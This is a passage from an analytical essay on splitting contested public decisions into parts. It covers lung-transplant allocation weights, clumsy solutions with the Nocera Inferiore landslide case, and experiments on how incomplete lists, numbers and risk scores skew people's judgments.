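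The committee started from the answers and then looked at the likely consequences. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses transplant data, simulated four sets of weights. The weight on efficiency, which mostly rewards short distances, ranged from 6 to 40 per cent. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew curves showing how much of one goal the committee would have to give up to get more of another. For example, as the weight on distance fell, deaths fell fastest at first, while the distances lungs travelled grew fastest towards the end.

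The committee used these curves to narrow the range, and the registry simulated six more versions. Three gave equal weight to survival on the waiting list and survival after a transplant. The other three gave waiting-list survival about twice as much weight, as the old medical score had.

| Weight on efficiency | Waiting-list survival counts | Waiting-list deaths | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) | Lungs likely to fly |
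|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | | 435 | 23.38% | 195 | 81% |
| 10% | The same | 260 | 23.44% | 353 | 79% |
| 15% | The same | 269 | 23.64% | 283 | 73% |
| 20% | The same | 280 | 24.08% | 236 | 69% |
| 10% | About double | 231 | 23.71% | 345 | 78% |
| 15% | About double | 236 | 24.07% | 288 | 74% |
| 20% | About double | 247 | 23.86% | 245 | 71% |

All six versions greatly reduced deaths on the waiting list. They also reduced flights, even though the typical lung travelled further, because more lungs went to hospitals within driving distance and fewer went on medium-length trips.

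The committee chose the first of the six. The version with 10 per cent for efficiency and double weight for the waiting list had 29 fewer waiting-list deaths than the first, a shorter median distance and fewer flights, but slightly more patients died after their transplants. Miller and Alcorn say the committee's choice was justified because equal weights gave the best combined survival. The table doesn't clearly support this. A difference of 0.27 percentage points in deaths after transplant would outweigh 29 waiting-list deaths only if the simulation covered more than 10,000 transplants, which is several years' worth in the United States. Their combined measure may have counted survival differently. They also argue that how long a lung will benefit its recipient should count as much as urgency, which is an ethical claim that a simulation can't test.

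The committee departed from the exercise's weights when they would have had effects the participants couldn't have foreseen. It cut the weight on living donors from 12 per cent to 5, because very few of them need a lung and the points would have been taken from other factors. It kept the 20 per cent for children, since the curves showed little benefit from going higher. For blood type, the MIT analysis suggested that a weight above 10 per cent would overcompensate and leave patients with types A and AB worse off than the others, and in the registry's simulations, results were most equal at around 5 per cent. The committee therefore combined the two procedures by having people state weights, using simulations to see what those weights would do, and then revising them.

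#### The mistake about blood type O

Patients with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any type. The old rules partly protected type O patients by ranking patients with the donor's blood type ahead of those with a merely compatible type at the same distance. The new score replaced this rule with extra points for type O patients.

The simulations had indicated that type O patients would receive more transplants, according to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). But after three months their share had fallen, according to the *Implementation notice* from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which operated the system for OPTN. According to the six-month report, as cited by Medical Xpress (2024), lung transplants overall had risen by 11.2 per cent and fewer patients had died waiting, but transplants for type O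 patients had dropped from 646 to 601. Type O patients who did receive lungs had to become sicker before getting them than under the old system, according to a committee summary from OPTN (2023).

The fault seems to have been in the simulation. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating* states that the live system had screened out incompatible blood types correctly. The committee had therefore chosen its weight for blood type using simulated results that were partly wrong, and asking the public again about its values could not have revealed the error.

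In August 2023 the committee compared several new rating scales. It kept the weight at 5 points but changed how the score divided them among blood types. The revised scale gives type O patients all 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. The board approved the scale on 22 September, and it took effect five days later. Transplants for type O patients rose over the next three months. Monitoring caught the mistake fairly quickly, but for half a year the score had disadvantaged some of the patients it was meant to help.

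The later results look good overall, though the evidence is thin. MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation* reports that mortality on the waiting list fell from 11.2 to 4.1 per cent, and from 34.5 to 6.5 per cent among the most urgent 5 per cent of patients. The overall fall is 63 per cent, not the 75 per cent in the headline. The comparison also starts before OPTN's 2017 change to how far lungs could travel, so we can't credit the new score with the whole improvement.

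#### Changing the weight on distance

The score determines who gets a lung only if procurement organisations follow the list. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, documented a rise in organs going to patients out of order, and linked the rise for lungs to the new score. The patients at the top of a list were now often at many hospitals, each of which had time to consider an offer. A committee member calculated that working through the first 20 patients could take 11 hours. An organisation with a pair of lungs to place might well skip to a hospital it expected to accept them.

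The lung committee considered three ways of giving more points to nearby hospitals, each with simulated results. The option that gave efficiency a 15 per cent weight shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the typical number of hospitals among the first 25 patients from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, though within the margin of uncertainty, and short patients and children might receive somewhat fewer transplants.

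The committee rejected all three options, and 12 members voted to keep the score as it was and monitor it (OPTN, 2025, meeting summary). Out-of-order placements had already begun to fall, and some members thought the options treated a symptom. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if they had to. Nine chose the 15 per cent option and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted it as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025, board summary). The committee's second vote let the board describe the 15 per cent option as the most responsible one available, even though the committee had wanted none of them.

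The board had reasons to act, because a carefully weighted score doesn't protect anyone if the people placing the lungs ignore it. HRSA argued that out-of-order placements had affected about 90 per cent of patients on waiting lists for organs, and board members wondered whether the recent improvement would last once attention faded.

The change took effect in May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes it as raising the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent, reducing the other weights in proportion, and replacing the rating scale for distance. The new scale matters much more than the new weight. By the published formulas, a patient whose hospital is 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to score about 1.3 points less for distance than a patient at 400 nautical miles. The difference is now 9 points, but it would have been only 1.9 if the weight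 had risen to 15 per cent and the scale had stayed the same.

We can translate this into days of life, as we translated the bus plans into boardings. Suppose the nearer patient can expect to survive the coming year without a transplant, and the two patients are otherwise alike. Under the old score, the distant patient came first if she could expect to live less than about 275 days. Under the new score, that threshold is about 102 days. Someone asked only whether efficiency should count for 10 or 15 per cent would not have known that the answer could change the threshold this much.

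OPTN invited public comments after the board's vote, and many people wanted the old weights back. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, objected that the board had overruled its own experts and had not consulted the public first. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha challenges the proportional cut, which looks neutral because it treats every other component alike. He would reverse the change, but if the five points for efficiency must come from other components, he would take them all from the points given to children, whose lead he considers too large for any adult to overcome. Under the formula, though, an adult close to death can already outscore a teenager in stable condition. Sinha also points out that nobody has published an analysis of how the three changes since 2023 have together affected patients with blood type O. The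 board's measure expires after twelve months unless the board votes to keep it.

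## Combining several definitions of the problem: clumsy solutions

The lung committee could ask the public for weights because everybody was weighing the same criteria, such as urgency, age and distance. The bus town's weights also depend on a shared list of criteria. A resident who thinks the council should let several bus firms compete cannot express this by choosing a weight between boardings and coverage, because the assistant will pick one of the council's networks whatever weight she gives.

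The council could add the number of competing firms to the list, but it would have to decide whether more firms are better. She thinks they are, while her neighbour, who wants the estates to run their own service, thinks competition would leave the estates with no buses. Until people agree on whether a higher number is better or worse, they can't give the criterion a weight. They also can't discard a plan for being worse on every criterion, because they disagree about what "worse" means.

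A clumsy solution combines several definitions of the problem instead of choosing one. *Clumsy solutions for a complex world* (Verweij, Douglas and colleagues, 2006) argues that successful solutions to pressing social ills tend to be clumsy, and uses global warming as its example. According to *The Case for Clumsiness* (Thompson and Verweij, 2004), the law professor Michael Shapiro coined the term "clumsy institution" to escape the assumption that people who face contradictory definitions must choose one and reject the rest. In Roberts' collaborative strategy, stakeholders work towards a specification that all of them can sign, but people who build a clumsy solution may still disagree about the problem after they have agreed on what to do.

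### Four outlooks

Verweij and colleagues expect few definitions because they trace them to four ways of organising social relations: hierarchy, individualism, egalitarianism and fatalism. The anthropologist Mary Douglas first developed this approach, which its users called cultural theory. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* notes that many now prefer the name "plural rationality theory" to avoid confusion with other kinds of cultural analysis.

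Thompson and Verweij derive the four from two measures. "Grid" is how far assigned roles, such as rank, sex or office, limit what a person may do. "Group" is how far commitment to a social unit limits what they may do. Group is extremely strong for monks who give up their property and depend on the monastery for everything. It is weak for a trader who picks her own partners and can't count on their help if things go badly for her.

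| Outlook | Grid | Group | View of nature | View of fairness | Answer to environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | High | High | Stable within limits that experts can find | People receive what their rank or need entitles them to | Experts set limits and the state enforces them |
| Individualism | Low | Low | Resilient | Those who put the most in get the most out | Markets, invention, and trial and error |
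| Egalitarianism | Low | High | Fragile, with everything connected | People end up equal | Simpler lives and strict precaution |
| Fatalism | High | Low | Without any pattern | There is none in this life | "Why bother?" |

In this theory, how people organise and how they see the world reinforce each other. Someone who works in an office with ranks and rules tends to notice problems that ranks and rules can solve, which makes the office seem sensible. But every part of social life contains traces of all four outlooks, so the labels describe arguments better than they describe people. The outlooks matter most when the facts are unclear. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* describes them as a filter through which people define an issue when nobody knows all the possible outcomes or how likely they are.

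Thompson and Verweij found three of the outlooks in the climate debate of the early 2000s. Earth First!, an egalitarian movement without formal leaders, blamed industrial civilisation, and egalitarians more generally wanted rich countries to cut their emissions drastically and live more simply. United Nations agencies and most governments saw the problem as a lack of global planning, and wanted a treaty to settle who should cut emissions, by how much and when. Free-market organisations such as the Cato Institute doubted that there was much of a problem, and trusted inventors to solve whatever problem there was. Fatalists didn't campaign, because they thought nothing would help.

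In the bus town, a resident with a hierarchical outlook might say that the buses, the trains and the school day don't fit together, and that a qualified planner should coordinate them. An individualist might say that the bus company has no reason to improve while the council guarantees its income. An egalitarian might say that the town gives the best transport to people who already have the most. A fatalist might say that the buses will run late under any plan. *The role of worldviews in the governance of sustainable mobility* reports similar preferences, linking hierarchy to order and security, individualism to freedom and speed, and egalitarianism to less travel and more care for the environment.

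The town's two camps each contain a mix of these outlooks. One resident may want frequent buses on the main road because they reduce pollution, and another because they would attract enough passengers to pay for themselves. The two would vote for the same network but disagree once the company raised its fares.

### Why one outlook may not be enough

Thompson and Verweij call a policy "elegant" if it optimises around one definition of the problem and excludes the others. They expect such a policy to fail, partly because people with different outlooks notice different things, so a policy based on one outlook deals with only part of the problem. They also expect it to fail because it ignores the views of a large part of the public, who may block it or stop trusting the officials who made it. Many people would accept both points without accepting the theory.

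More distinctively, Thompson and Verweij argue that no way of organising can survive on its own. A purely egalitarian group has no vote or leader to settle disputes, so it may talk for ever or expel the people who disagree. A hierarchy that nobody challenges is liable to corruption and tunnel vision. Markets need courts to enforce contracts, and people to protest when wealth becomes concentrated. The argument is weaker for fatalism. Thompson and Verweij suggest that hierarchies need people who resign themselves to orders, and that competition needs "suckers". This explains why other people might find fatalists useful, but not why fatalists would want a clumsy policy.

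Their main example of an elegant policy is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. They thought it was too hierarchical because it assumed that only a binding agreement between governments could prevent climate change. They also thought it did too little to encourage competition that might make cutting emissions cheap or even profitable. In June 2004 they wrote that the treaty had collapsed because Russia would not ratify it, and they took this as evidence that an elegant policy could not even get started. But Russia ratified it later that year, and it came into force in February 2005. They may still have been right about the treaty's weaknesses, since the United States stayed out and few of the countries that had ratified it were then meeting their obligations.

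### The landslides at Nocera Inferiore

A more detailed test comes from Nocera Inferiore, a town in southern Italy. In May 1998, rain set off more than 100 landslides in about 16 hours on a mountain in Campania, killing 159 people in five small towns. Nocera Inferiore lies 12 kilometres from Sarno, the worst hit of the five, below a similar mountain called Monte Albino. On 4 March 2005, a landslide there killed three people and caused more than €10 million in damage.

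The region's emergency commissariat proposed a large programme of protective works, and the town council rejected it in 2008 with the support of many residents and local associations. Scolobig, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Design and testing*, the report of a research project in the town, put the cost of the plan at €30 million. Only about €7 million was available, which was not enough to protect everybody completely. Some people would therefore have to live with more risk, leave their homes, or accept construction on their land.

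The researchers arrived in 2010, when the town had still not decided what to do, and began by finding out how people there defined the problem. They read official documents and press reports, interviewed 43 people with a stake in the decision, held two focus groups, and collected 373 questionnaires. The people they spoke to gave several explanations of the danger, including poor monitoring of the mountain, bad management of the forest, industrial activity, and uncontrolled building. Each explanation suggests a different remedy and culprit.

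In *Compromise not consensus*, Scolobig, Thompson and Linnerooth-Bayer (2016) used the theory of plural rationality to sort what people had said into a few definitions, each of which joined a problem to a solution, whereas a decision analyst would normally have asked for weights at this point. Engineers from the University of Salerno then designed a package of measures to match each definition. Every package had to fit the same budget, so nobody could win the argument by promising more than the town could afford.

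Eighteen participants discussed the packages over six meetings, partly in working groups, and could add ideas of their own. The researchers also held 14 other meetings with the public, working groups and local authorities, and ran a website and an online discussion. After the working groups listed what they agreed and disagreed about, the residents considered a compromise proposal along with estimates of the risk that would remain.

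They agreed on a better warning system, regular monitoring and surveys of the mountain, and "active" works, which keep soil and debris from starting to move. They argued much more about "passive" works, such as barriers that stop debris on its way down, especially on private land, and about moving people out of the most dangerous areas. They never agreed on what the problem was, but the 2011 report says they moved towards a compromise while keeping their deeply held beliefs, as the theorists of clumsy solutions had hoped. Michael Thompson, one of those theorists, co-wrote the 2016 article, so it isn't an independent test.

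#### What the engineers could check

The engineers could answer many questions in ways others could verify. Studies of the mountain, some at a scale of 1:1,000, identified ten basins and nine open slopes where material could start to move. The researchers also mapped 520 buildings below. An engineer can use such a survey to estimate how far a given mudflow would travel, which houses it would reach, and whether a proposed channel is wide enough to carry it. A second engineer can repeat the calculation, and an accountant can check that a package fits the budget.

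These calculations could not determine whether a family should leave its home to reduce its risk of death, or whether the town should build a barrier in one person's garden to protect another's house. Scolobig and colleagues list the level of protection, the risk people will accept and the division of the budget as questions for the community. Even with a perfect estimate of the remaining risk, residents would still have had to decide whether it was low enough.

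weADAPT's *Co-designed nature-based solution in Nocera Inferiore, Italy* reports that trusted university scientists helped to reconcile the different perspectives by presenting new evidence and ideas. In a final questionnaire, participants said they had learned about landslides and how to limit the risk. This counts against Thompson and Verweij's claim that policy stories are "curiously immune" to scientific facts. It suggests that people with different outlooks can accept the same map even if they disagree about what to do with it.

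#### What the town built

Residents reached their compromise in 2011, and building began in 2018, after a long tender and a transfer of money from the region. According to weADAPT, the town repaired the slope, lined three channels, and added stone-filled wire cages and vegetation to them to reduce erosion. It also built small debris barriers and footpaths. The work cost €637,000, about nine per cent of the €7.2 million that weADAPT says was eventually set aside for protection. Relocation remained a source of conflict.

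Most of these works were active measures, the kind participants had already agreed on. So the process may have helped the town carry out the least disputed part of the compromise, but it didn't settle the hardest questions. weADAPT calls the residents' part in the design fundamental to the choice of natural materials over concrete, but it also lists the shortage of money among the main reasons. The council had also rejected the commissariat's plan two years before the researchers came, so the town might have chosen something similar without them. weADAPT doesn't evaluate how the works have performed, and its account relies on data that Scolobig herself collected.

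### Writing several specifications

The case of Nocera Inferiore suggests a general method for dividing a wicked task when people disagree about the criteria. For each definition of the problem, someone writes a specification that its supporters accept as their own. Engineers or an AI system then look for a plan that meets each specification, and check each plan separately against the same budget and facts. The people concerned compare the plans and negotiate, and the result goes back for another check.

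Suppose the bus assistant writes three specifications. With the same running times as before, each bus uses 78 service hours a week.

| Outlook | What the specification requires | Plan | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Every bus connects with a train | Six routes with a bus every 30 minutes | 936 |
| Egalitarianism | No home is more than 300 metres from a stop | Twelve routes with a bus every hour | 936 |
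| Individualism | Buses run only where they fill up, and other residents can choose their own transport | Two routes with a bus every 15 minutes, and taxi vouchers worth the other 376 hours | 1,000 |

The assistant can show that each plan meets its own specification and the budget. A resident can then see what her neighbours want as a concrete network, and that the plan she prefers has drawbacks too. For example, it may lack the two buses an hour that the egalitarian plan provides and that she would need for a hospital shift.

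After some argument, the residents agree on one main-road route with a bus every 15 minutes, six hourly routes through the estates, and vouchers for the rest. The ten buses use 780 hours, which leaves the value of 220 hours for vouchers, and everyone gets part of what they asked for.

This plan can still fail. The individualist plan assumed that a taxi firm would keep cars on the estates if it could expect at least 100 voucher trips a day. The forecast was 160, but that was for estates without buses. If the new hourly buses take 90 of those trips, only 70 are left and the firm withdraws its cars. Residents who gave up an evening bus in exchange for vouchers will then have no evening bus and no taxis to use the vouchers on.

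Each piece of the compromise had passed a check as part of another plan, so that check no longer applied. The combined plan needs its own specification, and the people who made the deal have to supply it. Each group should write down the terms on which it agreed, such as a way home from the station after the last bus. The assistant can then test the whole plan against those terms and the budget, and bring it back to the residents if it fails.

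The assistant can also search, without any weights, for a plan that is better than the compromise by at least one group's own standards and worse by no group's. For example, shifting an estate bus's timetable by five minutes might let it meet a train without making anyone walk further or wait longer. If the search finds no such plan, the compromise may still be unfair, because one group may have had better negotiators.

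Using several specifications takes more work than using one. An AI assistant that can plan one network can plan three with little extra work, but interviews and negotiations still take people's time. The work at Nocera Inferiore took two years for a single mountainside. A town in a hurry might skip the interviews and ask the assistant for an "egalitarian" specification based on the theory alone. The result would probably be plausible, but the egalitarians on the estates might not recognise it as their view. They should see examples of what it allows and forbids before anybody plans a network around it.

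The outlooks also imply different ways of running the negotiation. Thompson and Verweij say that egalitarians would deliberate as equals until everyone agreed. People with a hierarchical outlook would have experts listen to everybody and then put together the compromise, while individualists would let opponents challenge one another under fixed rules, without needing consensus. Thompson and Verweij think that none of these would work alone and recommend a mixture, which they admit is itself a clumsy answer. Nocera Inferiore used elements of all three: engineers designed the packages, residents deliberated, and the packages competed.

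### Objections to the theory

A common objection is that grid and group are matters of degree, so they shouldn't produce exactly four outlooks. Adding a middle value to each measure would produce nine. Thompson and Verweij concede that this is "quite reasonable", but reply that Manfred Schmutzer and Wyllis Bandler modelled social relations as a matrix of transactions and found only four solutions, which match the four outlooks. Someone would still have to show that this model fits the residents of a town. Thompson and Verweij also concede that their list overlaps with many earlier ones, and take this as support for it. The support is incomplete, because several of the earlier lists have no equivalent of fatalism.

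A council can use the four outlooks as a checklist to find definitions of the problem that nobody has mentioned yet, even if four isn't the right number. It can then ask residents whether any of the plans deals with what they see as the problem. If some residents reject every plan, the assistant needs to write another specification.

The claim that clumsy policies succeed is harder to test. Thompson and Verweij say that they can recognise insufficiently clumsy institutions in hindsight, but this is too easy. Almost any successful policy contains some regulation, some private initiative and some appeal to fairness, so an observer can call it clumsy. If a policy fails, the observer can say that one outlook had too little influence. The channels at Nocera Inferiore could count as a clumsy success, because officials, engineers and residents all helped to shape them, or as a fairly elegant egalitarian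 project, because environmental groups had wanted natural materials from the start. In a better test, one group would rate policies for clumsiness before the results were known, and another would judge the results without seeing the ratings.

Ney and Verweij (2015), in *Messy institutions for wicked problems*, compared 17 widely used decision procedures. They judged six most likely to start the kind of dialogue that leads to clumsy solutions, seven least likely, and four nearly good enough. Their comparison could help a council choose a procedure, but they based their judgments on Mary Douglas's theory, so the ranking isn't independent evidence that the theory is right. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which consulted the residents of Tacoma about arsenic, now uses the idea of clumsy solutions to organise public participation, but official use isn't evidence of success either.

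#### Outlooks and factual claims

Thompson and Verweij also reject the clear separation of facts and values, along with cost-benefit analysis and other methods that use a single scale. They argue that each outlook determines what its holders accept as evidence, and that nobody can prove or disprove a policy story. This is partly true, because people who disagree about the problem will want to measure different things. But their individualist story about the climate included a factual claim, that nobody could yet say whether people were causing any warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since called human influence on warming "unequivocal". People can drop the claim and still prefer markets and invention to treaties.

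The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson drew attention to this danger by showing that Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, who founded the cultural theory of risk, both took denialist positions on climate change. When Verweij and colleagues defended the theory against him in 2022, he replied that they had misrepresented him, since he had neither claimed that cultural theory leads to climate denial nor extended his criticism to other cultural theorists. The dispute therefore does not refute the theory, but it shows why each factual claim needs its own check, whoever makes it. In the bus town, the plan should take a resident's distrust of the council seriously, but if she also says that nobody uses the evening bus, somebody should check that claim by counting the passengers.

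#### Who is missing

The residents who discussed the packages at Nocera Inferiore were a small, selected group. Volunteers from seven local associations helped collect the questionnaires, and they may have had more trouble reaching people who belong to no association. Some of the associations also campaigned for particular measures. Taxpayers elsewhere in the region, who would help pay for the works, had little part in the discussion.

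Fatalists are the hardest to include. Thompson and Verweij define a clumsy institution as one that excludes none of the four voices, but also say that fatalists have no voice in the climate debate. Someone who believes that nothing will change is unlikely to attend six meetings. In the bus town, an interviewer could visit people who gave up on the buses years ago and ask what went wrong. If they say that the council never keeps its promises, the assistant can add a requirement that passengers get an automatic refund when a bus doesn't come.

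## How checked components affect the judgment left to people

If nobody interviews the residents who gave up on the buses, only the councillors who receive the finished plan can notice that it leaves these people out. Splitting the task relies on the councillors noticing this, and on their judging the remainder no worse than they would have judged the whole task. But they may overlook considerations missing from the assistant's report, or give too much weight to whatever it measures. Psychologists have tested for both mistakes, mostly with decisions much simpler than planning a bus network.

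### What people do with a missing branch

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with a branch for each kind of cause. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risks of nuclear plants and other complex systems. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice that a tree is incomplete, using one for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. The students then divided 100 failed starts among the branches they saw.

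Students given an incomplete tree should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results, and the last column is derived from them.

| Who saw the incomplete tree | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Missing share moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
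| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The 93 students with the full tree attributed 39 per cent of the failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 per cent to "other". When those three branches were left out, "other" rose by only 6.2 points. Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed, such as the battery, which rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent. A second study had the same result, and people with an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list of dangers can therefore make the whole system look safer.

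The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. But in their figures, the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share, compared with 16 per cent for students on the same tree. The groups were small (only 13 mechanics saw the full tree), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely. An experienced bus driver will probably notice more gaps in a plan than a councillor, but not all of them.

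There are several possible explanations. The visible causes may come to mind more easily. People may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a visible branch, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three and concluded that ease of recall is a broad threat to such estimates and that uncertainty about categories adds to the problem. That uncertainty makes part of the error look more reasonable, because someone who sees no branch for the starting system may count a loose cable as a battery problem.

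Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities drift towards equal shares for whatever categories the analyst has chosen. This drift can't fully explain the fault-tree results. With four categories, an equal share is 25 per cent, so a drift from 46.8 per cent should stop somewhere between the two, but all three groups gave "other" less than 25 per cent. The drift does give whoever writes the list considerable influence. Fischhoff and colleagues found another source of such influence when they presented one branch as two and it seemed more important. A criterion's weight also increases when somebody splits it in two.

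In the bus town, the assistant might warn that a plan could lose passengers because of roadworks, a shortage of drivers, higher fares or other causes. The experiments suggest that the council will give too little weight to "other causes". They are weaker evidence about values, because the students were estimating how often things happen rather than deciding what matters to them. People can remember what matters to them without a list, as a councillor would if her own mother couldn't walk to the stop.

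### What a number does to a trade-off

People can also give a consideration less weight because it isn't expressed as a number, even when they can still see it. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants in total. In a typical experiment, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. Everybody got essentially the same information, but the researchers randomly chose which of the two qualities to express as a number and expressed the other in words, symbols or bars. People tended to favour the option that was better on the quality expressed as a number, which the paper calls "quantification fixation".

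The table gives the share of people who chose the same option under each presentation. The last column is Cohen's *h*, which measures the gap between two proportions. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Choice | Participants | Form of the other quality | Its stronger quality was the number | Its weaker quality was the number | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | Symbols | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.379 |
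| Summer intern | 1,000 | Letter grades | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.355 |
| Conference location | 1,000 | Words, with a key | 78.0% | 60.8% | 0.377 |
| Worker to hire, with a cash bonus | 1,000 | Bars | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.245 |
| Charity to receive a real dollar | 602 | Bars | 56.0% | 25.9% | 0.623 |

In the hiring experiment, participants earned more if their worker did well in a trivia game. A worker's score in a maths game predicted this better than a score in a game about angles. Participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 6 per cent less in bonuses than those who saw the maths score as a number.

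In an experiment about promotions, two thousand people chose between two software engineers. The first had a 95 per cent chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70 per cent chance of staying with the firm. The second had an 80 per cent chance of advancing and a 90 per cent chance of staying. When both chances were given as numbers, 27.9 per cent chose the first engineer, and when both were given in words, 32.7 per cent did, which isn't a statistically significant difference. But the share rose to 44.2 per cent when only the chance of advancing was a number, and fell to 21.8 per cent when only the chance of staying was.

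People may not realise that the number has influenced them. In one experiment, participants chose between a cheaper restaurant and a closer one, and more of them chose the cheaper one when price was given as a number. Chang and colleagues then showed other people the same options and asked which quality mattered more. About three quarters said cost, whichever quality was given as a number. If the same is true of councillors, asking them afterwards whether their priorities have changed won't reveal the number's influence.

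Chang and colleagues think the main reason is that numbers are easy to compare. They tested this by asking people to choose between two proposals for a neighbourhood park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. With scores such as 75/100, 84.1 per cent chose the more beneficial park when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0 per cent did when efficiency was. When the researchers wrote the same scores as awkward fractions such as 51/68, the figures were 72.7 and 78.4 per cent, so the quality given as a number no longer had an advantage. In the charity experiment, the effect was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, so councillors who feel that way may need the most help. Actual skill with numbers made no clear difference.

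This bias depends on some considerations being given as numbers and others in words. The earlier table gives both boardings and coverage for the bus plans as numbers, so the bias shouldn't favor either one. But if the report says that plan B will carry 44,000 passengers and that some people "may feel unsafe" waiting for the bus after dark, the passenger count will get extra weight that nobody decided to give it. The participants chose quickly and alone, though, and a council that spends three months debating safety at dark bus stops may be less biased.

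### Risk scores and AI analyses

In those experiments, the number replaced a description of the same quality. A risk score, by contrast, may give people new information, so it can improve their predictions and also change how much they care about risk. Ben Green and Yiling Chen separated the two effects in a 2021 experiment with 2,140 lay participants. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others whether to approve government loans. Both decisions require people to balance risk against another aim, such as a defendant's freedom or an applicant's need for help.

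The scores improved predictions, but they also changed what people did about a given level of perceived risk, although no one had asked them to adopt a stricter policy. In the loan decisions, people became more cautious, which reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent. In the decisions about defendants, they reacted more strongly as perceived risk rose, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. These changes counteracted the benefits of the better predictions.

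Green and Chen's participants weren't judges, and their decisions didn't affect whether anyone was detained. In 2023 Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk score in randomly chosen cases. Overall, the score made little difference to the judge's decisions. Someone who has made the same kind of decision for years may have settled priorities that a score doesn't easily change. Councillors redesign a bus network perhaps once in a career, so in this respect they are more like Green and Chen's participants.

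The evidence about language models is less direct. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work, and reported in 2025 that those with more confidence in the AI said they did less critical thinking. Many said their effort shifted towards verifying the AI's output and fitting it into their work. This is consistent with the worry that people will check what is in an analysis and stop looking for what is missing from it. But the survey relied on people's accounts of their own thinking, and a correlation can't show that the AI caused the difference. People may reasonably think less hard about easy tasks, and they may also trust the AI more on those tasks.

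A version of the fault-tree experiment would be a better test. Researchers could ask two groups of councillors to make the same decision, and give only the first group an AI system's analysis with one important consideration removed. They could then count how many people in each group raise that consideration. If more people in the second group raised it, the analysis would have made the first group worse at the part of the task the split leaves to people.

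### The case for judging part by part

People would not necessarily do better without the components, because overall judgments have faults too. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people how likely it was that three independent events would all happen. The combined probability can't be higher than that of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the participants consistently respected this limit. As a group, they greatly overestimated the combined probability. Suppose a bus plan works only if the company hires enough drivers, the roadworks finish on time and the college keeps its timetable, and each of these independently has an 80 per cent chance. The plan then has about a 51 per cent chance of working (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A council that relied on its general impression would probably put the chance higher.

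The best-known evidence for structured judgment comes from interviews that Daniel Kahneman redesigned for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which was a poor predictor of who would make a good soldier. Kahneman told them to ask factual questions about six traits, rate each trait separately, and only then close their eyes and give an overall score. The sum of the six ratings predicted recruits' later performance much better than the old interviews had, and the overall score did just as well as the sum.

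In 2019 Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a similar procedure for business decisions, the mediating assessments protocol. Decision-makers choose in advance which aspects of an option to assess. They have each aspect assessed on the facts and as independently as possible. They wait until all the assessments are in before forming an overall view, and can then use their intuition.

This is encouraging for the split, because the interviewers' overall judgment was good after they had rated the separate traits. But they had talked to the recruit and done the ratings themselves, so they could have noticed something that none of the six ratings covered. Councillors who receive finished components from an assistant have had no such conversation. The army could also test its list of traits by checking later which recruits had become good soldiers. In the bus town, people disagree about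 what a good network is, so no later result can show that the council had the right list.

Structure can also make judgments more consistent, which matters even when there is no right answer to compare them with. Hal Arkes and colleagues (2010) had people evaluate colleges and job applicants as a whole or one characteristic at a time. In the two studies of colleges, the separate ratings, once combined, followed the given characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. The combined ratings also agreed better with the choices people made between pairs of colleges, but only when there were 10 colleges to rate, not 60. Participants still preferred to give an overall rating.

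A town comparing several plans on agreed qualities should therefore rate the plans on each quality separately. The fault-tree experiments are more relevant when the list of qualities may be incomplete, and Chang and colleagues' experiments are more relevant when only some of the qualities have numbers. In a wicked task, the town will probably face both conditions at once.

### Safeguards

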